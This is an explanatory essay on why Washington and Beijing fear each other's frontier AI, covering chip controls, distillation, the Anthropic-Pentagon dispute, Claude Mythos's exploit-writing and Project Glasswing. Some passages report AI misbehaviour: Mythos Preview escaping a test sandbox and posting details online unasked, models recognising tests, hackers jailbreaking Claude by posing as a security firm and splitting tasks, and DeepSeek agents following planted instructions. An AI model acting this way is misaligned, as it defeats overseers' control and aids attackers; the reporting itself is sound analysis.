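# Why rival governments fear each other's frontier AI

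## Frontier AI and the governments that compete over it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and each government treats the other country's models as a security problem. Officials worry that the rival will use its models against them, that a lead in AI could turn into military or economic dominance, that spies or competitors will copy their own side's models, and that a poorly controlled system will cause an accident that crosses borders.

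Specialists on both sides of the competition mean roughly the same thing by "frontier AI." The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a mostly Chinese group, defines it by what systems can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term in nearly the same way.

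### What the models are and what they need

A model of this kind is a large network of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. Developers feed it enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm changes the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The resulting strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so a stolen copy of the weights can be worth a great deal.

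Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download for free. This helps researchers and firms that could not afford to train a model themselves. But the developer cannot recall the model or monitor what people do with it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet.

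Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect its abilities, because another model can be trained on its outputs and acquire some of its skill. This is called distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the outputs of its R1 model to improve a second model, reportedly for about $10,000 on top of the cost of the second model's original training. Some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. That limit matters less to a country that is behind.

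Chips are much harder to copy. The first and most demanding stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes many more. Newer models also work through a problem in written steps before they answer, so each question requires more computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Limiting a rival's access to chips is therefore an obvious way to slow it down, and Washington has restricted chip exports to China since 2022.

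The same model can write software, find security flaws and serve an army because developers train it for breadth and because the jobs overlap. A programmer fixing a bug reads the code, works out what it will do with an unexpected input, and tests the guess. An intruder does the same, then writes an attack instead of a repair. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Much military staff work also consists of reading, summarising, planning and programming. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the American government's uses of Claude, the model family made by Anthropic, the company Amodei heads. The World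 Internet Conference group's study, which is meant to build common ground, acknowledges that military uses matter but does not cover them, although they are the uses that most trouble defence ministries.

Much of the fear concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do most or all human cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Neither term has an agreed test, so two officials can predict AGI for the same year and expect quite different things. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that models more often recognised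 when someone was testing them. That weakens the tests that any reassurance would depend on, including the developer's own.

### Why the matter lies mainly between two countries

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, places the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". In August 2026, the writer Dror Poleg charted the group's data on notable models and found that the two countries accounted for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. By Epoch AI's count, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China contained 15%. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025.

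These figures are hardware counts from incomplete records, and similar amounts of hardware can produce very different levels of ability. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model that matched Elon Musk's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully cleaned and selected its training data. A government cannot infer a rival's capabilities from its share of chips, though the share is a fair guide to who can compete at all.

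Russia has the intelligence services and the motive to use advanced AI, but no Russian company builds models near the frontier, so the country is mostly a user or possible thief of other countries' models. Germany, Japan and France once ranked high in scientific supercomputing but now have only marginal shares of the large AI clusters. Taiwan's chip factories are indispensable. Any of these states could suffer from an accident or an attack, but none is in a position to overtake the two leaders soon.

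### How each state relates to its laboratories

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and spy satellites. The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments that fear foreign models must therefore assess commercial products whose makers answer to investors and customers and also, to a degree that outsiders find hard to judge, to a state.

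The US government's control over American AI labs has grown, though unevenly. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces this growth from 2023, when the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make developers hand over safety-test results. An order of June 2026 rejected licensing of frontier models and set up a voluntary channel through which companies can show the government a model 30 days before release. Around the same time, officials had Anthropic temporarily restrict Fable 5, a model the company considered ready, over a reported way around its safeguards, and nobody could say with confidence which agency had the authority to decide. The essay calls this trend "soft nationalization", in which labs stay privately owned but the government has a growing say over who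 gets access to their models and when.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the best evidence of the limits of that influence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

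On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to serve the department without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused, and said the two threats contradicted each other because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. Hegseth chose to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

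The company sued in two courts, because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that officials were at that time discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November.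 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, since the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The American government does not simply command its companies. It could punish Anthropic, which puts the cost in the billions of dollars, but it did not get the signature it wanted, and a judge struck down part of the punishment. This may not reassure foreign governments much. Anthropic's terms already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and the surveillance exception protected only Americans. The California court also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could not directly see how the department used the model. Hegseth had also told the company that many other suppliers had never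 raised such concerns.

China's government has more ways to press a company and, perhaps for that reason, less need to seize one. The Cairo Review essay calls this approach "state steering". Officials register models before release, review firms' data and cybersecurity, allocate computing power, place state orders and give informal guidance that companies seldom ignore. State-owned enterprises build computing centres and draw private developers into national projects. The "AI Plus" policy, which calls for spreading AI through industry, services and government, is mainly economic. A 2025 law reaffirms the place of private firms in the economy. Beijing could take over a laboratory, but the best engineers might leave and the work might slow, which would make the laboratory less valuable.

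The essayist also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American ones openly supply the Pentagon. This lack of evidence deserves only slight weight, because China publishes little about such ties. Amodei says that Anthropic cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, including some that the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies, but he does not say whether any of the firms build frontier models.

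Each government has reasons to discount the other's distinction between company and state. Contract clauses and court rulings constrain a government in ordinary times, but military planners worry about crises. In April, the Washington appeals court cited an active military conflict when it refused to suspend the blacklisting while the case went on. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Anthropic affair as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security once a technology becomes strategically central. Reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, supported that view. Amodei's statement refusing the Pentagon probably did too, since it opens with a commitment to defeating "our autocratic adversaries". A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that Anthropic and the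 Pentagon agreed about China even while they argued over two contract clauses.

American analysts likewise often treat Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised, and they can cite a 2017 law that obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Both readings have some basis, but they mistake a power the other state could use for one it is already using. A planner who has to prepare for the worst has little incentive to correct that error.

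### A short chronology

- **July 2017:** China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models of the time on several reasoning tests.
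- **April 2026:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations.
- **September 2026:** After a summit between the two presidents, the United States announced an official dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month.

### What a government asks about a rival's AI

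A government wants to know what a rival's AI can do, what the rival will use it for, and what could go wrong by accident. Public models show only part of what the rival's AI can do, because companies may not have released their strongest ones. How the rival will use the technology depends on orders that nobody has yet given and that a crisis could change overnight. Even a state with no hostile plans may have a laboratory that loses control of its own system. An intelligence service might learn a good deal about one of these questions and almost nothing about the others.

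## What Washington and Beijing fear from each other's models

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gave the fullest Chinese account of what American AI might do to China. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. The essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI. In *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a report carried by Business Standard, Bloomberg called the essay one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI so far.

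Chen lists six risks, which the finance portal 金融界 reprinted in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Hostile forces could use AI to undermine the political system. AI is changing attack and defence in computer networks. It makes spying and leaks easier. Countries that lead in AI can shut others out of it. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions unsettle the way China governs its society. And AI is transforming war. Five of these risks involve a foreign adversary, and only the one about algorithms is mainly domestic.

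An essay under a minister's own name is better evidence of Beijing's position than a leak, but Chen, the security minister, also used his to seek more authority. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, and new laws, so he has a reason to describe threats vividly. China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, left out the names of the two American models he had singled out, possibly because President Xi Jinping was due in the United States eleven days after the essay appeared.

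American fears are spread across threat assessments, joint warnings from several agencies, export rules, and company reports that officials cite. Comparing them with Chinese fears is uneven because much of the evidence for Chinese fears comes from one essay, whereas there is an official American warning about almost anything.

### Cyberattack: Beijing and the Mythos case

Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking had entered a new phase. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's release of its model to selected defenders in May. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws in bulk, link them automatically into an attack path, and complete complex hacking tasks at much lower cost. He saw this as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

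Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he gave no example of an attack (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). The omission is probably significant, because his ministry does make such accusations. In October 2025 it publicly accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time. An intelligence service may not disclose an intrusion it has detected, but on the public record this is a fear about what the models could do.

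To attack a program, someone needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an outsider make the program misbehave, and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested the model there in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked Mythos, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up anything it found with a working demonstration. Another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and mattered.

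One discovery was a flaw in FFmpeg, a free program that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, where the number 65,535 means "no slice". Frames in ordinary videos have a handful of slices, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that one slice is numbered 65,535. The program then treats empty space as part of that slice and writes data where it should not. The flaw had survived for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into an actual attack.

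The larger advance was in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the internet. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, without specific training for it, so any country that builds better general models should expect to acquire it too.

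These accounts come from the model's developer, but outsiders broadly confirmed them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos improved on earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. It also found that Mythos could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks without human help, a limit that Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* highlights. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits, roughly seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in discovering flaws was less clear.

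### Who could use Mythos, and who could not

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it, through Project Glasswing, to companies and foundations whose software much of the world depends on, so that they could fix flaws in that software before others built similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States. They include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. In the announcement, Anthropic says it has discussed the model's "offensive and defensive" abilities with American officials, and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

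In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and predicts that many other companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October the company folded the programme into a wider scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify. Claude remains officially unavailable in China, but Chinese programmers use it widely.

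Analysts at the China office of IDC, a consulting firm, made the most developed Chinese case against this arrangement, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates it at length. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices run a lot of open-source software and general-purpose operating systems, in which Mythos has found serious flaws. Glasswing's members learn of these flaws early and can use the model to fix them, while Chinese firms must find and fix them unaided. Chinese firms therefore stay exposed for longer and pay more for defence, and attackers will gain similar abilities in the meantime. The analysts add that Glasswing's members share research and train people together, so China's security industry keeps falling further behind.

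The argument is only partly right. When the maintainers of an open-source program fix a flaw, they publish the fix, and a Chinese hospital can install it on the same day as an American one. Glasswing's work on Linux or FFmpeg therefore protects Chinese users too. The members also couldn't fix flaws as quickly as the analysts assumed, so everyone, including the members, was exposed in the first weeks. In April more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed, and by June Anthropic said that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

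But the insiders did have an advantage, because they knew about some of the flaws before the details were public. Anthropic allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers and publishing the details. During that time, a small group of mostly American organisations could take precautions that nobody in China knew to take. Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from a published repair, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn known flaws into exploits, which puts anyone slow to update at risk. No Glasswing member had a reason to examine software that only Chinese companies make and use. A Chinese official who assumes that American intelligence can learn what American companies know could fear that it would use a list of unrepaired flaws to break into Chinese systems. There is no public evidence that anyone used the list that way.

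Other Chinese commentators, speaking for themselves and not for the state, were less alarmed, or alarmed about different things. ChinaTalk found slightly grudging respect in the technology press, even though some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI". A security researcher writing under the pseudonym Wen'an thought it sensible to let big companies test their defences first, because the model would let unskilled people attempt serious attacks. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that shared its values. It also warned that trailing laboratories could no longer learn from the best models if those models stopped being public.

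In August, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied China access even for normal purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* and The Standard repeat Bloomberg's report, so they do not corroborate it. According to the same sources, Beijing had no immediate plan to act but was drafting countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies first, such as sanctioning American ones or adding them to its list of restricted entities. A penalty would have little effect on Anthropic because it does no business in China.

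Chen's essay, published a few weeks later, names the same model for the same reason, which makes the anonymous account easier to believe, though it does not repeat the question about access. Fearing the model and wanting access to it are reasonably consistent, since the only good defence against a machine that finds flaws is to find them first.

### Cyberattack: Washington's version

The American fear starts from intrusions that hackers carried out without advanced AI, which would let them do more and work faster. In February 2024 the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had got inside American energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

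The first detailed example came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six points in each attack. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

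Anthropic, which ran the model and saw the traffic, says this did happen. The link to the Chinese state is less certain, because Anthropic published little technical detail that others could use to check it, and Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations. The model was also American. In cyberspace, the two governments largely fear the same models, with Beijing worried about how Americans will use them and Washington about what Chinese hackers will do if they gain access.

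In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could transform hacking and cyber defence within months rather than years. In September, Martin found that reports of software flaws had since reached record levels but that attacks had not risen in proportion. So far, then, the warning has come true only for finding flaws. Defenders may have been doing most of the searching, or some attacks may be unknown because attackers do not announce their successes.

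Martin also describes two pieces of evidence from 2026. Days before Chen's essay, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to automate vulnerability research and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The company identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, which suggests that such work now requires much less skill. Leaked technical documents also appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure and possibly for training AI to support such attacks. Chen does not mention China's own offensive operations.

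### Military use

Chen wrote that whoever uses algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more precisely and strike more accurately will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cited the US-Israeli war with Iran, in which, by his account, AI combined intelligence, recognised targets and supported commanders' decisions. He concluded that AI was moving from a supporting role in warfare to a leading one. American officials would have little reason to dispute the general picture, since their own agencies were already using Claude to plan operations. No public source establishes how much difference the models made to any battle.

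China has not fought a major war since 1979, so American analysts have to work from its doctrine, purchases and research papers. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which commanders use AI and large quantities of data to find weak points in American forces and coordinate strikes on them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. Their work shows interest and some competence, but not that commanders rely on such a tool.

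Washington also fears that a rival will give machines too much control over weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, wrote in 2021 that it saw little evidence of America's competitors testing autonomous weapons as rigorously as the United States did. This is weak support for the fear, because a secretive army may test its weapons rigorously without publishing the evidence. The point has also become harder to press since the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", because a Chinese official can now reply that the Pentagon insisted on removing the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare.

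### Political control and propaganda

Chen lists political security first. The term means the Communist Party's hold on power and the institutions and ideology that support it. China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026, and he warned that hostile forces could use faked audio and video, machine-written articles and automated accounts to spread rumours and set people against one another. He thinks they can now do this cheaply and in bulk. He speaks of "cognitive warfare", an attack on what people believe.

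Chen gives no example, but the suspicion has some precedent. Reuters reported in March 2024 that President Trump had authorised the Central Intelligence Agency in 2019 to use false online identities to spread unfavourable stories about Xi's government. That operation did not need generative AI. Nobody has publicly shown an American campaign that used a frontier model against the party, and the fear seems to rest on how much cheaper the old methods have become. Chen's category is also broad enough to cover both a foreign intelligence operation and a Chinese citizen who used a chatbot to write something true and unwelcome.

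American officials worry about propaganda too. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, the intelligence agencies judged that the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to produce fake news and imitate people online. Officials also worry that Chinese models spread the Communist Party's views. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. DeepSeek gives its models away, so these answers can appear in products whose users have never heard of the company. It is unknown whether they change anyone's opinions.

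Surveillance is the best documented of Washington's fears about Chinese AI. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies over their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. That older technology mostly recognised faces, and the Chinese state used it on its own population. Language models could extend the surveillance by reading what people write, including abroad, and summarising it for the police. In February 2025 OpenAI said that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose owners used ChatGPT to work on code for a tool that searched Western social media for calls to protest against China. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool.

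Beijing has a similar complaint, which Chen classes as espionage. He wrote that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather data from the web and build profiles, and that they collect state data, trade secrets and private information about citizens. Anthropic's limit on surveillance does not address this complaint, since it covered only Americans.

### Copying and theft

Complaints about distillation began with companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Amodei later made a similar accusation against the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. In July, after Moonshot released a system said to rival the best American ones, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual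 property. China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a warning about distillation.

The accusations rest on account records that only the companies can see. They are credible, since distillation works and the incentive is plain, but they do not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude and how much from the laboratory's own work. Distillation also differs from breaking into a laboratory, because the student model learns from answers that the developer was selling, though in breach of the terms of service. Anthropic argues that the student model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make distillation a security problem as well as a commercial one.

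Ordinary theft has also occurred. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while building a business in China. Neither his case nor the distillation campaigns involved copying a model's weights, which would be a more serious loss.

China's leaders worry less about theft of their country's models, because many of the best ones are open-weight and so already public. Chen worries about data. He wrote that careless Chinese users had already caused large leaks by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products, which sends it abroad. He also criticised open-source agent tools, because outsiders could take control of the devices they run on. He named "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, a program that operates a user's computer. American politicians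 have similar concerns about Chinese chatbots. In April 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives warned that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China. Both governments' concerns about data have a basis, since anyone who types into a foreign service hands over the text. Neither government has published evidence of what the other's intelligence services did with such data.

### Exclusion from the technology

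Much of what Chen says about exclusion describes policies already in force. He complained that countries with an advantage in theory, models and computing power invoke national security to blacklist companies, control exports, monopolise technical standards and build closed-source systems. The chip controls of 2022 and the absence of Chinese organisations from Glasswing fit the description, though the accusation that Washington monopolises standards is harder to support than the rest. Business Standard notes that Xi had objected in a July speech to stretching the concept of national security, so the minister was following an established line.

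Access to American models can end abruptly, as it did in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that night. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The Next Web's account of Chinese anxiety in August mentions the ban but not its end, which makes American policy look more settled than it was.

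The order covered allies as well as rivals, so it did not single out China. But a government willing to cut off Britain and Japan for two and a half weeks would presumably cut off China for longer. Chinese laboratories can respond with open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off once people have downloaded them. Chen called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. Martin reports that analysts see the open-weight strategy partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and gain influence over standards abroad.

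American officials fear that China will shut the United States out of materials and markets, not that it will deny them a model. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. In June it restricted exports to two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon had put Alibaba and the carmaker BYD on a list of firms with military links. American officials also worry that the rest of the world will build on cheap Chinese models. President Trump said in August that he was considering tighter controls on AI but did not want them to put the United States "second to China".

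### An accident on the other side

None of Chen's six risks is an AI system escaping its operators' control. He comes closest when he mentions opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is responsible, but those are administrative problems. Chen and his ministry leave out the danger of losing control, but other parts of the government discuss it. One day after the essay, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists "loss of control" as a core risk and concentrates on robots and autonomous agents. The framework is guidance, not law, and it covers AI in general rather than American laboratories.

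Beijing could make a more pointed complaint about Mythos Preview, which broke out of a restricted environment during testing and posted information about how it had done so on the open internet. Anthropic's testers had asked it to try to get out, but not to publish anything. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder what a stronger model would do, and whether Anthropic would notice in time. However, the incident is publicly known because Anthropic disclosed it, so a count of published incidents would make the more open laboratories look more dangerous.

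American officials have said more about the safety of Chinese models, though mostly about how easily people can misuse them. In 2025 tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in the material they were reading. A system that strangers can redirect this easily might cause an accident, but the tests measured safeguards, and both countries have since replaced that generation of models.

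Each government treats loss of control more as a hazard of the technology than as something the other side will inflict on it. Neither has pointed to an accident in the other country that harmed its own people. People discussing the risk in the two countries also barely respond to each other, as the weekend of Chen's essay shows. On Saturday, Amodei argued that AI was outpacing its safeguards and proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, which leaves China out. On Sunday, Chen published his six risks and did not mention the proposal. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed the American calls to slow down.

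### Which fears mirror each other

Washington and Beijing have nearly the same fears about cyberattacks, military use and data. Apart from the names, Chen's paragraph on hacking reads much like part of the Five Eyes warning. Each side also expects the other's military to use AI to see and strike faster.

The country with the better models fears theft, while the country without them fears permanent exclusion, so a single decision can reassure one government and alarm the other. Keeping Mythos away from China made it harder to misuse or distil, but also gave Beijing its best example of a closed technology that Americans could use against it. If Chinese laboratories took the lead and stopped giving their models away, Washington would probably complain of exclusion and Beijing of theft.

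The fear for regime security is one-sided. American officials regard foreign propaganda as a harm to elections and public debate, but they do not write as though a chatbot could bring down the constitution. Chen, however, writes as though enough free political speech could threaten the party. A promise not to attack power stations would not reduce that fear. To remove it, the United States would have to limit what its models say about China, which no American government could easily offer.

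## Why defensive moves look threatening to a rival

Washington and Beijing each prepare for what the other could do with AI, even though few of their fears rest on a declared plan to attack. Each side's preparations then alarm the other. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure.

The German-born political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). States have no higher authority to protect them, so each must provide for its own safety. If one state enlarges its army purely for protection, its neighbours cannot know that it won't attack, and a prudent neighbour enlarges its own army. This gives the first state a new reason to arm. All of them end up spending more and in greater danger, even though none wants another's territory.

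In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. He thought it depended on whether attack has the advantage over defence, so that a state gains by moving early, and whether outsiders can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Fortresses cannot be used to invade, for example, so a state that builds only fortresses shows its neighbours that it does not intend to attack. Jervis combined the two conditions into four situations.

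| | Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities | Rivals can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states behave aggressively | The dilemma is mild, but a state may still attack later |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma is real, but a state can often protect itself without endangering others | "Doubly safe": states can spend less on defence |

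Leaders act on what they believe about this balance, and they can be wrong. Before 1914, European strategists thought attack had the advantage and made plans that depended on moving first, but the trench warfare that followed favored defenders. Some scholars reject Jervis's scheme because attackers and defenders can both use most weapons. Charles Glaser, who defends the scheme, replies that the useful comparison is between a world in which both sides have a weapon and one in which neither does. That version of the test suits AI better, since almost everything in AI can be used for both attack and defense.

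### Attack and defence in AI

Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a government that knows its rival has a model like Mythos still knows very little about what the rival intends to do with it.

It is less obvious which side the model helps more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe concluded in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that more effort at finding flaws probably helps attackers at first and defenders later. As a simplified example, suppose a program has ten flaws, an attacker and the program's maintainers search for them independently, and the maintainers immediately repair whatever they find. The attacker can use only the flaws that the maintainers missed. If each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws on average (10 × 0.1 × 0.9). If better tools raise both chances to 50%, the average rises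 to 2.5. At 95%, it falls to about 0.5 because the maintainers also find nearly all the flaws.

The result changes if only one side gets the better tools. If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each flaw and maintainers still have a 10% chance, the attacker has between eight and nine usable flaws. A Chinese official might see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, in roughly this way, at least for software that only Chinese organisations use. The example also assumes immediate repairs, but Anthropic reported that repairs had become the bottleneck. So attack may well have the advantage for now, and defence could have it in a few years if both countries have good models and can install repairs quickly.

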